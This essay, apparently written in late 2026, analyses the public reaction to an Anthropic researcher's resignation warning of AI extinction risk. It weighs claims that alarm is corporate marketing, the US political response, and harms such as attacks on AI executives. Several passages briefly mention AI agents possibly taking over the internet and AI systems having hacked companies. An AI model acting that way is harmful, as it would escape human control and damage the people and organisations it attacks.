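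Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risk but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible. Coxon also wrote that the industry's staff sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before 2030.

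Companies usually distance themselves from a departing employee who says such things, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

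Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Geoffrey Hinton, asked about Hubinger's estimate on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, called it "not unreasonable". Ball recounts that the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a 3,800-word essay on Saturday 12 September calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that no competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports both statements. But Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists on the day of Coxon's post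 that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

The Pentagon rejected the warning. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, was suspicious that a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station overnight to ask for regulation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing Current Affairs, asked why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not the extinction forecasts are right. Marcus complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and of posts calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence.

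Marcus also pointed out that Coxon, who had worked at both companies, was well placed to report what their staff believe but had much less authority on whether they are right. That depends on how wars, governments and supply chains work as well as on how to train a model. Much of the coverage did not separate what the staff believe from whether they are right. Hubinger's reply strongly confirms that some of Anthropic's researchers are worried, but it adds only one more opinion about the danger itself.

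### Why this warning spread

Others had said much the same before Coxon, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares their audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon was less senior than Leike but reached at least 16 times as many people.

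Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public was already angry about data centers. Opinion trackers found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity bills. When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone outside the industry had a grievance against AI that his warning could add to.

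In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal gave other reasons: Coxon was leaving the industry, his claims were severe, and AI systems had just hacked several companies. The hacks matter most here because they are the only reason on either list that is also evidence about the danger. If they explain most of the difference in audience, people were responding partly to new facts, but if data centers explain most of it, people were mostly angry about something other than the danger.

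Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", an idea from Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it repeated. This can happen as easily to true claims as to false ones, so the 100 million views aren't a reason to believe Coxon more or less than Sharma.

### Whether alarm serves the companies

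Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a gaffe or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Marcus raised a similar suspicion in 2023, when Altman and other executives signed the statement on extinction. TerraDaily quoted him asking why anybody who really saw an existential risk would work on AI at all. Critics have suggested three ways alarm might benefit AI companies: it advertises the product, it brings rules that only large companies can meet, and it attracts investment.

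A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise that power. An early example is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world reported on it as too dangerous to release, and OpenAI released the full version that November. The argument also fits the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who think AI is magical are more eager to use it.

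But the September warnings were poor advertising. Companies want software that follows instructions, and Hubinger told 37 million viewers that Anthropic doesn't know how to make sure superintelligence will. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and his finances are partly consistent with that. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still holds OpenAI shares, which would gain value if he were secretly promoting the industry, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an indirect way to raise their price.

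Ball makes a broader version of the argument, which these facts don't refute. He says the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that its members now seem to believe it. If so, Hubinger could be sincere and still be spreading the industry's story. Ball also reports Emily Bender's complaint about how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Her complaint is fair, because many reporters assumed that the people who build a technology know best what it will do to the world.

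Ball's claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is harder to defend. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about intelligent machines decades before OpenAI existed, and Nick Bostrom, whom Ball mentions, was an Oxford philosopher. The computer scientist David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concerns are much older than the companies. In the same testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. The worry is too old to have been invented to sell chatbots, but companies could still use it for that purpose.

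The regulation argument is that large companies want rules because rules hurt their smaller rivals more. If a law required safety tests that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, calls this "regulatory capture", according to Ramkumar. In the investment firm a16z's 2023 essay on AI, Marc Andreessen compared campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers because a ban let them sell whisky at a higher price.

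Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. They may never have done so, but they have called for regulation that suits them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals nicknamed the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it hard for smaller brands to catch up.

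AI companies' lobbying doesn't fit very well with the theory that the industry as a whole uses alarm to get regulation, because the industry spends so much to prevent regulation. Altman's suggestion to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license powerful models does fit. But OpenAI opposed California's bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, while Anthropic gave its final version cautious support. In 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to fight strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that in May industry leaders persuaded the president to drop an oversight order that much of his own base might have liked.

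The content of a law is a better test of regulatory capture than the lobbying around it. The heavier duties in California's 2025 law on the most capable models apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law burdens the largest companies and mostly spares start-ups. A licensing system could easily burden start-ups more than large companies. The charge of capture is therefore worth making against particular proposals, though it fails against some.

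Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He writes that every time the doomers scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is important enough to deserve unprecedented investment. This is plausible, because an investor who becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible may want to own some of it. The argument probably describes DeepMind's early funding and the founding of OpenAI fairly well.

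It's much less clear that warnings attracted investment in 2026. Neither Marcus nor Jacobin compares investment before and after particular warnings, and by then investors could look at the companies' revenue. On Monday 14 September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, stocks slipped because slower construction would mean less demand for chips and building materials. This is weak evidence against the theory, since it covers only one morning's trading. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a legal reason to be candid. Nolan notes that they must disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before they list.

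Other parts of the industry clearly think alarm is bad for business. In his essay, Andreessen called public discussion of AI "hysterical fear and paranoia" and said that developing AI was a moral obligation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly the whole industry, has called the risks overblown. Sacks talks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and competition from freely available models.

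Critics disagree about whether the companies are motivated by money. In a later essay, Newport wrote that the companies were acting "outside market interest", probably because of an unsettling ideology. Someone building superintelligence out of conviction may be more dangerous than someone doing it for profit, but isn't running an advertising campaign.

### What a motive can and can't show

Even if Anthropic's marketing department had written Hubinger's post, the chance that AI kills everyone would be the same. A danger can be real even when a company benefits from drawing attention to it. Cigarettes cause cancer, for example, even though Philip Morris had selfish reasons for wanting tobacco regulation.

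A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. If employees would issue warnings equally often whether or not it was serious, because warnings help sales, then hearing one should leave the estimate at 10%. If an employee has nothing to gain and would be three times as likely to speak out if the danger were serious, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, so the estimate rises to 25%. If the listener later discovers that this employee was working for the marketing department, the estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. The discovery doesn't affect evidence from elsewhere, such as Hugging Face's own account of being hacked.

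People who offer reassurance deserve the same skepticism, because they have financial interests too. Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down, and Sacks is an investor. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger because of Anthropic's listing ought to dismiss Huang because of Nvidia's sales, and then judge the evidence without relying on either of them.

### The political response in the United States

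Coxon's warning had its quickest political effect in Congress. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Congress was slower to legislate, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Ramkumar found little agreement on what the rules should be, even within each party.

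President Trump at first took the opposite position. Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, reports that on 13 September he rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added. The next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same series of posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. He also phoned Huang during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

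Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and a group of AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title covers ordinary chatbots too. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. The commitments are voluntary. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

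In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, reported on 9 November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", and seemed open to working with Democrats on them. But he didn't want rules so strict that China would get far ahead (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). His opposition to strong regulation hardly changed between September and November, although his tone changed a good deal.

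No published memo or account from an official shows that the White House changed its tone because of public opinion on extinction, and there are several other explanations. Public fear is still a possible cause, since the order of events fits and ABC News describes AI as having become a political liability.

U.S. AI policy began to change before September. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes two directives from early June, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, as signs of a more cautious approach. Trump had postponed the executive order in May. An official told The Daily Beast that Sacks wanted a lighter approach, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thought the order didn't go far enough. Less than two weeks after the postponement, Trump signed a weaker version. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive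 Order* cites two officials who said senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. The order asked companies for access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, cut from 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of this as the industry's "latest victory". These accounts describe Trump responding to aides and executives, and they barely mention voters.

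The July hacks are another explanation. They alarmed the public, but they would have worried security officials even if the public had never heard of them, so public alarm and official concern may have risen together without either causing the other. Amodei and Altman had also asked for government help, and a voluntary accord was roughly the least demanding way to give it. The midterm elections were on 3 November, days before Trump's remark about guardrails, so he also had general reasons to sound agreeable to Democrats.

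Polls give little support to the idea that politicians were responding to growing public alarm, since Americans' overall view of AI barely changed between March and the end of September. But politicians may have thought it had changed. A senator who sees a post with 100 million views, and gets calls about it from constituents, might reasonably worry about voters without waiting for a poll. That would still be a real effect on politics, but it would come from the alarm politicians perceived.

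Data centers are a much better example of public opinion changing policy, because the steps are easy to follow. Residents objected to particular buildings, the officials responsible heard them, and projects stopped. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. But residents were worried mainly about noise and electricity bills, and most of this happened before Coxon resigned. The example shows that the public can restrain AI companies, but not that fear of extinction has done so.

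### What fear has cost

Fear is unpleasant, and people who spread it ought to count that as a harm. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, wrote that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next." That is a reporter's impression, and good evidence about distress over AI is scarce. For climate change, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Nobody seems to have done a study of that size on distress about AI extinction. The student surveys of "AI anxiety" mix fear of extinction with worries about jobs and using the software.

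Forlini's main complaint was that Coxon didn't tell readers what to do, and research on health warnings suggests that this matters. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages. They found that such messages usually change people's attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they include something the audience can do, such as quitting smoking. Coxon's advice was mostly for AI researchers, whom he urged to demand different conditions, but most of his 100 million readers were not AI researchers.

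The most serious harms so far are threats and violence against people who work on AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI might attack them. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who they said had written about AI driving humanity to extinction.

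The expected-loss argument doesn't justify such attacks even on its own terms, though someone who takes it seriously might think it does because eight billion lives are at stake. Burning down an executive's house wouldn't stop that company or its competitors from training their next models, and it would discredit the people who are trying to get safety laws passed. Very few people who fear AI have resorted to violence. In Jain's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, which would be tens of millions of Americans, but only a handful of attacks are known.
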